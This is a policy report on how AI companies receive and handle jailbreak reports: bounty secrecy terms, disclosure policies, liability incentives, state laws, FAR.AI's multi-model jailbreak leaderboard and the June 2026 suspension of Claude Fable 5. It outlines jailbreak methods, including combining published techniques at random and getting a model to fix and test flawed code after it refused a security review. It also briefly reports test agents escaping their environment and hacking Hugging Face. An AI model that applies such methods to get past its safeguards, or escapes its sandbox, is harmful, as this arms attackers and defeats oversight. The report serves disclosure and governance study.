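Lorenc's story is a warning about this option, since a team with a good AI model needed very little information. How much an outline gives away probably depends on how new the technique is. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its July 2026 tests belonged to a known class of attack, and attackers learn almost nothing from the name of a class they already try first. An outline of a new class could save them months. The target matters too. Keeping one more jailbreak secret protects few people if the model is as cheap to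 break as Grok 4.5, but more if finding another would cost thousands of dollars.

Publishing nothing is safest if a patch might be incomplete and the possible harm is severe. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem, and developers of other vulnerable models may never hear of it. Requiring silence may also drive capable people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite largely critical Hacker News comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One commenter was interested in the subject but thought an NDA "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many experts stay away. Still, people who refuse to sign remain free to post what they find on social media, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers do.

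### What companies allow

Few AI companies have published any rule about jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies, using the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaking, three accepted reports of it and eight excluded them. By contrast, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (copying a company's model by querying it).

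The overall figures make the companies that matter most for jailbreaks look worse than they are. Many of the 264 companies sell data-analysis platforms that attackers would find hard to reach. Among companies that provide their own models, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI. The researchers finished collecting policies in August 2025, before some current programs had started.

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation might be infeasible. The first reason makes sense when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not when a jailbreak helps someone make a chemical weapon that would harm other people. The second is a reason not to promise a complete fix, but it doesn't justify refusing the report. Meta excluded behavior that nobody could consistently reproduce.

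Piao and colleagues argue the companies' side more strongly by comparing AI models to spell-checkers, which also improve abusive messages, though nobody reports this as a bug. On this view, critics expect AI companies to prevent harms that nobody expected earlier software to prevent. The comparison works best for abusive text, which people can write unaided. Unlike a spell-checker, a jailbroken model might give someone an ability they lacked.

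A policy can also protect the finder. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. But people who look for jailbreaks may not benefit, because probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules and a safe harbor may not cover types of flaw that the policy excludes. Some policies also leave a cautious researcher unsure what testing is allowed. One prohibits any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems". Only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI contained guidance on disclosure. Promised response times ranged from a fixed limit, such as 90 days, to as soon as possible.

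People who want to report properly struggle to find the right place to do it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew that CERT/CC might help. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content offers none of these options.

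These counts overstate the options open to someone who finds a jailbreak. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forms that allow public disclosure are for security vulnerabilities, and Google's and OpenAI's security programs exclude most jailbreaks. The forms also don't request all the information that recipients need. Most ask only for the model's name, although a developer trying to reproduce a flaw also needs to know the version and whether the finder used the website, the API or another company's product. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, which coordinators consider critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

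Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its chatbot. They could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but they couldn't describe the method behind a jailbreak and weren't promised a response. SpaceXAI's bounty rules send model problems to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper reported the chemical-weapons jailbreak to that address in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. This is his own account of one message, so it doesn't show how the company treats most reports. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers told several providers of language software about a shared weakness, got little response and found that most had not fixed it.

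Anthropic's cyber program for Fable 5 is far more open than its biology bounty. It pays nothing, but anyone may submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish once they have coordinated the timing, and report the same technique to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government acted against the model. Another possible reason is that a leaked biology technique could contribute to harm that no later patch would undo. That would explain why the biology bounty's secrecy continues after a fix only if Anthropic doubts that its fixes are complete.

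The bounty NDAs also leave it unclear whether a hunter who sells a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. A paid hunter could therefore be less free to protect the public than an unpaid one.

### Proposals and their costs

The simplest proposal is to limit what NDAs cover and how long they last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions that let participants notify governments and report a technique to every affected developer. They would also let participants publish a general description after the fix, or after a set period if no fix arrives. The main difficulty is that someone has to judge whether a description is general enough. Companies would tend to be too strict and finders too lenient, and publishing too much could not be undone. The exceptions for governments and other developers avoid most of this problem because they don't involve publication,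 so companies could adopt them first.

A second proposal is a published grading scale detailed enough for an expert in biology or security to predict how a company would rate a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. This would expose a company that regularly graded jailbreaks too low, but experts would have to spend time on appeals and see the dangerous answers.

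Longpre and colleagues call safe harbor for good-faith researchers essential, and Piao and colleagues recommend that companies without any reporting channel start with an email address and, ideally, a safe harbor. But it is hard to tell who is acting in good faith, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompts, and a criminal who is caught could claim to be doing research. A company could limit this abuse by protecting only people who report promptly and stop once they have shown that the technique works, so someone who extracts a complete weapons plan and never contacts the company would not be protected.

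The most ambitious proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organization that would coordinate the disclosure of jailbreaks as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, it would verify reporters' identities, grade submissions on a common scale and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names and pay them from a fund the developers supply. It would also publish figures on how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix.

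Such an organization would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal. It would also depend on money from the companies it grades, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Notifying everyone at once makes a leak more likely, so the organization would need to work out which models a technique affects before deciding whom to tell.

Companies already have a partial substitute in an agreement the Frontier Model Forum brokered for sharing safety information among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. It doesn't give outside researchers a place to submit findings.

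Longpre and colleagues have built a tool that avoids some of the risks of a clearinghouse. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an open-source form for reporting any kind of AI flaw. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise it shows only relevant questions, six of them required, and produces a report that software can read. Reporters can download the report without giving a name, or select recipients from dozens of developers, databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC, and send it to all those selected at once.

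By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report, so there is no central store to steal. The reporter decides who receives it, which protects independence but could lead an inexperienced person to send a jailbreak that still works to too many recipients. The tool also can't make a company answer. Its designers acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system and that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their software to it. Security researchers used prototypes to file reports on real flaws, but the designers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

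### What embedded evaluators may publish

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside evaluators much deeper access than any bounty hunter gets, and more freedom to publish. These evaluators mostly study whether models behave as intended and how much AI is speeding up AI research, so their work has little to do with jailbreaks. But their contracts show how a company can protect confidential information without silencing the people who have seen it.

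Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR, the first partner under the new terms, has six people in Anthropic's offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

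OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. The table compares the terms of Anthropic's biology bounty with the terms that evaluators have described in most detail.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of print | What the outsider may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic under earlier terms | Anything, including the whole review | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic made no redactions |
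| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Sensitive information, but not the findings as a whole | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
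| Anthropic's biology bounty | All jailbreaks, even fixed ones | That the program exists and that the hunter belongs to it |

A right to publish does not guarantee that readers will see much evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, and Anthropic removed nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is probably because METR had seen far more this time. The earlier review relied on a single internal report, while the later one drew on details that Anthropic thought could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not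 discuss, so readers can tell how much of the argument rests on evidence they can't check.

OpenAI's terms include some restrictions that Anthropic's announced terms do not mention. Apollo, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

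Transluce's shorter pilot lasts six weeks, and it accepts no payment for the work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives someone other than the company's managers a chance to act on them.

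Critics say OpenAI has given evaluators less access than it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Limited access also restricts what evaluators can publish, because they can't report problems that nobody was allowed to tell them about.

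Bounty hunters could have a version of these rights without seeing any company secrets. A company could let hunters say publicly that they had reported a universal jailbreak, when they reported it, and whether it still worked on a later date. Customers and governments could then see whether the company had acted, and attackers would learn almost nothing about the method.

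## Why might a company prefer not to hear about a jailbreak?

A jailbreak report gives a company the chance to fix the flaw before someone misuses it, but it also creates work, may lead to a patch that annoys customers, and leaves a written record of what the company knew and when. Companies rarely discuss such motives openly, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from legal scholarship, lobbying and differences in how companies behave.

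### Liability

Under US tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write a computer worm, and the owners of the damaged machines sue the developer. If a researcher had emailed the developer about the same jailbreak months earlier, the email would help show that the developer could have foreseen the misuse. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warned that companies might avoid investigating or documenting risks for fear of creating such evidence.

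Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains that a record of this kind may help prove that a company's product caused an injury. It may also show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead a court to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation not to look, but regulators can require them to test their products and disclose dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation may be stronger for AI developers because they have no comparable regulator.

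Ignoring reports is also legally risky. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A company that ignores jailbreak reports will therefore look careless if its rivals fix theirs. Ramakrishnan found that AI companies sued over dangerous model behavior had always replied that they took reasonable precautions. In a case about a suicide, for example, OpenAI cited its testing of GPT-4o before release. A company that left safety reports unread would find that argument harder to make.

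A simple calculation shows when ignorance might pay. Let p be the chance that an unpatched jailbreak leads to a lawsuit over serious harm, and D the average payout. If the company reads the report and patches the jailbreak, the chance falls to fp, where f is the fraction of the risk that remains. The record raises the average payout to kD. Leaving aside the cost of the patch, reading the report saves money if:

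f × k < 1

If a patch removes 90% of the risk, ignorance is cheaper only if the record increases the average payout more than tenfold. If a patch removes only 20%, an increase of more than 25% is enough. Liability therefore gives a company little reason to avoid hearing about jailbreaks it can easily fix, and more reason to avoid hearing about weaknesses it can't fix or doesn't want to.

Legislators could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or treating doing so as evidence of reasonable care. They also mention strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Ramakrishnan now argues that strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, but companies would have even more reason to avoid evidence that their products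 cause harm. He discusses extra damages for companies that fail to discover and disclose harmful incidents, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough unless regulators or independent experts also checked companies' work.

### The dispute over Illinois bill SB 3444

A 2026 Illinois bill showed how much companies care about lawsuits over catastrophes. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly, and would have to publish safety and transparency reports. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including harm from chemical or biological weapons.

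Anthropic opposed the bill. Its spokesperson Cesar Fernandez told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

OpenAI's position is less clear. In April, Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, described the company as a supporter of the bill. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that OpenAI had said nothing about the liability protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this walking back its support. OpenAI was at least willing to back a bill that contained the protection, but its testimony doesn't show that it asked for that protection.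 Both companies later endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which became law in July.

SB 3444 could have given companies a reason to avoid reading jailbreak reports. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a known risk, so a company would have had a better chance of keeping the bill's protection from liability if it never opened a report than if it read one and did nothing.

None of this shows that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for fear of being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer liability as one possible reason for silence like SpaceXAI's, but an understaffed or disorganized safety team could also explain it.

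### Reputation

Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attackers, so a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, which they usually grade themselves. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said that one developer responded to what FAR.AI considered a severe universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority. He named neither company. The example shows how little a company's own grade can reveal, though the two companies may honestly disagree about which harms matter most.

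A company that invites reports will have more known jailbreaks than one that refuses them, even if its models are safer. Customers who simply count jailbreaks would therefore reward the company that refuses reports. A fairer measure would be how quickly companies fix serious jailbreaks, although a company could improve its figures by grading the difficult ones as minor.

Playing down a report can backfire, because the person who found the jailbreak may get frustrated and publish it. Admitting failures can also make a company more believable. Anthropic announced that four people got past its classifiers in its 2025 demonstration, which makes its later claims of success easier to trust. Independent comparisons also give a company less reason to understate a weakness, because outsiders can measure it.

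### Customers and competitors

Patching a jailbreak often means blocking more harmless requests, and the cost to the company depends on the subject. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model. This is irritating but probably costs Anthropic little. Overblocking costs much more in cybersecurity. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not so different from writing part of an operating system, and that coding agents bring in much of the revenue. A company therefore has a stronger commercial reason to resist a report of a cyberattack jailbreak than a report of a biology jailbreak.

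Defenses are better in biology partly for reasons other than commerce. Gleave says that developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to develop. The boundary between safe and dangerous requests is also clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

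When a company tightens its safeguards, customers who are tired of refusals can switch to a rival that hasn't. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. Despite this commercial pressure, both Anthropic and OpenAI have released models with cybersecurity safeguards that they knew would block legitimate work.

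### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company would benefit if another paid to find it and shared the result. Suppose four companies' models have the same weakness, finding it costs $50,000, and fixing it is worth $20,000 to each company. Together they would gain $80,000, which is more than the search costs, but no company would spend $50,000 on its own to gain $20,000.

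If n companies each gain v from a search that costs c, the search is worthwhile for the group when c < nv, but a single company will pay for it only when c < v. When c is between v and nv, nobody pays for the search unless the companies share the cost.

A company that finds a jailbreak has little reason to tell its rivals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall safety depends heavily on the weakest models. If three of four companies patch the jailbreak, the attacker can use the fourth company's model. The public gains little, but the three that patched avoid lawsuits and bad headlines, so they have a selfish reason to fix their own models and keep quiet about how.

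The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is meant to help with this problem, but there is little public evidence of how much its members use it. Companies do cooperate in other ways. For example, Anthropic drafted its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But Gleave describes a discouraging workshop at which someone proposed that developers notify one another before training models whose reasoning people can't read. The notice would have revealed nothing about the method, but people still resisted the idea because they worried about leaking intellectual property. A useful jailbreak report reveals much more than such a notice, although it also gives the recipient something to fix. Gleave thinks coordination will probably require a third party.

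### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The threshold ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, depending on the kind. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

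A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would therefore normally not count, because no one has been hurt and the user, not the model, is trying to get around the developer's controls. Even a serious incident may not qualify. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report this. When the laws do apply, companies have to report little more than a date and a short summary.

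The EU AI Act is stricter about testing. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, so they must keep some record of the weaknesses they find. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the Act defines these by their consequences, such as deaths, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that has caused no harm does not qualify either.

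Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the safety frameworks required of large developers don't become mandatory until a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Auditors will check whether companies follow their own frameworks, so they could catch a company that promises to act on jailbreak reports and doesn't, but perhaps not one that never made the promise.

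Legislators could extend mandatory reporting to severe jailbreaks that have caused no harm. Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover safety failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports so that finding problems does not count against them. But if the duty applied only to jailbreaks a company knew about, the company could avoid reporting by not looking for them. The law would work better if it also required companies to test their models and accept reports from outsiders.

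### Do most jailbreaks matter?

A company might also ignore jailbreak reports because it thinks most are unimportant. In *Jailbreaking*, a blog post apparently from about 2024, Van hamme wrote that companies did not care about jailbreaks and that he could not entirely disagree. Attackers had easier options, he argued, such as downloading an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a jailbroken chatbot gave them little information that they couldn't find with a search engine or in a textbook. He expected this to change as models became more capable.

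His argument about open-weight models is still strong. Gleave says FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. But the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a jailbreak of a closed model can still give an attacker abilities they can't get elsewhere. The comparison with search engines is out of date now that models can carry out long cyberattacks in tests.

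Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and take long-term work to fix. FAR.AI's tests cast doubt on the second reason. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much harder to jailbreak for biology than for chemistry or explosives, so Google can evidently build stronger safeguards where it makes the effort.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

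*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested leading models from four companies between late June and mid-July 2026. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The team applied the attacks to 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

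To save money, the team tested in three rounds. If an attack worked on at least half of eight requests in one domain, the team tried it on another 24. If it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in that domain, where it had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold to count as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
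|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal for at least one domain on Grok, compared with 6% of random attacks. For cyberattacks alone, random search could find a universal jailbreak of Grok for about $24.

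The gap between the models is too large to be a grading error. Automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also labeled, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The models with zero recorded universal jailbreaks may still have some. If 0.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, a test of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time.

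FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be much more effective against strong safeguards. This helps explain how the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The graders did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release, so OpenAI may have already fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI knew to look for.

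Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood every attack, are also the two companies that pay for jailbreaks. Their bounties may have helped, but Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered safeguards. OpenAI introduced layered safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the month it first offered to pay for jailbreaks, so the effects of the safeguards and the bounties are hard to separate. Company size is a poor explanation, because Google is far larger than Anthropic. Spending on safeguards and management's priorities are more likely to explain both the bounties and the test results.

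The results by subject also suggest that bounties were not decisive. OpenAI's biology bounties did not cover explosives or cyberattacks, yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks in those subjects too. SpaceXAI doesn't pay for jailbreaks, but it improved its defenses in biology. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse.

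Strong safeguards may also make a company more willing to offer a bounty. If a universal jailbreak costs $58 to find, a $25,000 award would be worth more than 400 times that, and the company would be overwhelmed with valid claims. It would do better to fix the well-known weaknesses before paying outsiders to find more. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out, so if Google or SpaceXAI starts a bounty for only some kinds of harm, those tests could show whether its safeguards improve faster in those areas than in others.

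## What happened when a reported jailbreak led to a model being withdrawn?

In June 2026, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for more than two weeks. The order came three days after the model's release and followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. According to CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but officials considered it a threat to national security, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

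### Two claims in one week

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The testing process described in the order did not exist yet. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that officials had not objected.

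Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for AI jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots as evidence and claimed to have extracted useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. Its spokesperson said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic also said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

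The two sides were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". A model's trained refusals are safeguards too, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if a minor one. Anthropic counted only techniques that bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

Amazon's researchers tested the model separately, and their report concerned only software security. Anthropic, which later reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, says the government's order came after officials learned of that report. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which describes Amazon and not Pliny. Some accounts confuse Amazon's claim with Pliny's. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines* (2026) names Pliny's viral post as the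 immediate cause of the order. The post may still have added to officials' alarm.

### The order of June 12

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of Amazon's role conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable*, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed only broader concerns about AI. Mowshowitz also cites an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. If so, Amazon was reporting the results of work the government had requested.

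An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but not explaining it.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

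The next day, Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the administration had therefore acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complains that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration by that evening and judged it minor, and officials may have taken this judgment as a refusal.

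The news outlet Semafor reported a second motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz cites reporting by The Verge that the suspicion arose from a brief incident weeks earlier.

### How serious was it?

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report while the model was offline. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit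 a flaw.

Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Anthropic called it a borderline case, a routine defensive task that the company had chosen to block as part of its safety margin. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

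Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result, because it was trying to get its product back on sale. Dozens of outside practitioners agreed with it in an open letter, arguing that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). But Moussouris, who signed the letter, said the other signers had not read the report. She got her copy from Anthropic, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

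The comparison shows that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but not that the same technique would fail on harder targets. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether a jailbreak can give access to abilities that only Mythos has.

The government's best case rests on this gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards stand between the public and what Sacks called a cyberweapon. Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was a terrible mistake, compares this argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage and so far eaten only two flowers. He replies that the bear never left, and suggests a test using real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who do not know where the flaw is would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker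 models. If the Fable group did better, the jailbreak would matter. Anthropic's published comparison did not include such a test.

Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order seemed to set. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so nobody could release new models if one such jailbreak were enough for a recall. An administration official described a narrower rule to Axios, under which only models at the level of Mythos or above were a national security concern. That rule would spare most of the industry, but a company with a model that powerful could still face a recall.

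Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to describe.

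### What the patch blocked and what it cost

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so the patch probably did very little to hinder an attacker using Amazon's technique. It did more to end the dispute than to prevent cyberattacks, unless the technique could have done more than Amazon showed.

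Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its praise for the old safeguards weakens the case for withdrawing the model. However, this account of the tests comes from Anthropic's summary, which includes no figures.

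Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders. False positives rose, though Anthropic did not say by how much. In July Moussouris was still criticizing "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power.

The order itself also caused harm. Organizations using Mythos 5 to defend their software lost access for two weeks, until the government let Anthropic restore it for some US users on June 26. The order interrupted the search for more jailbreaks too. Mowshowitz points out that the ban on foreigners shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best teams at finding them.

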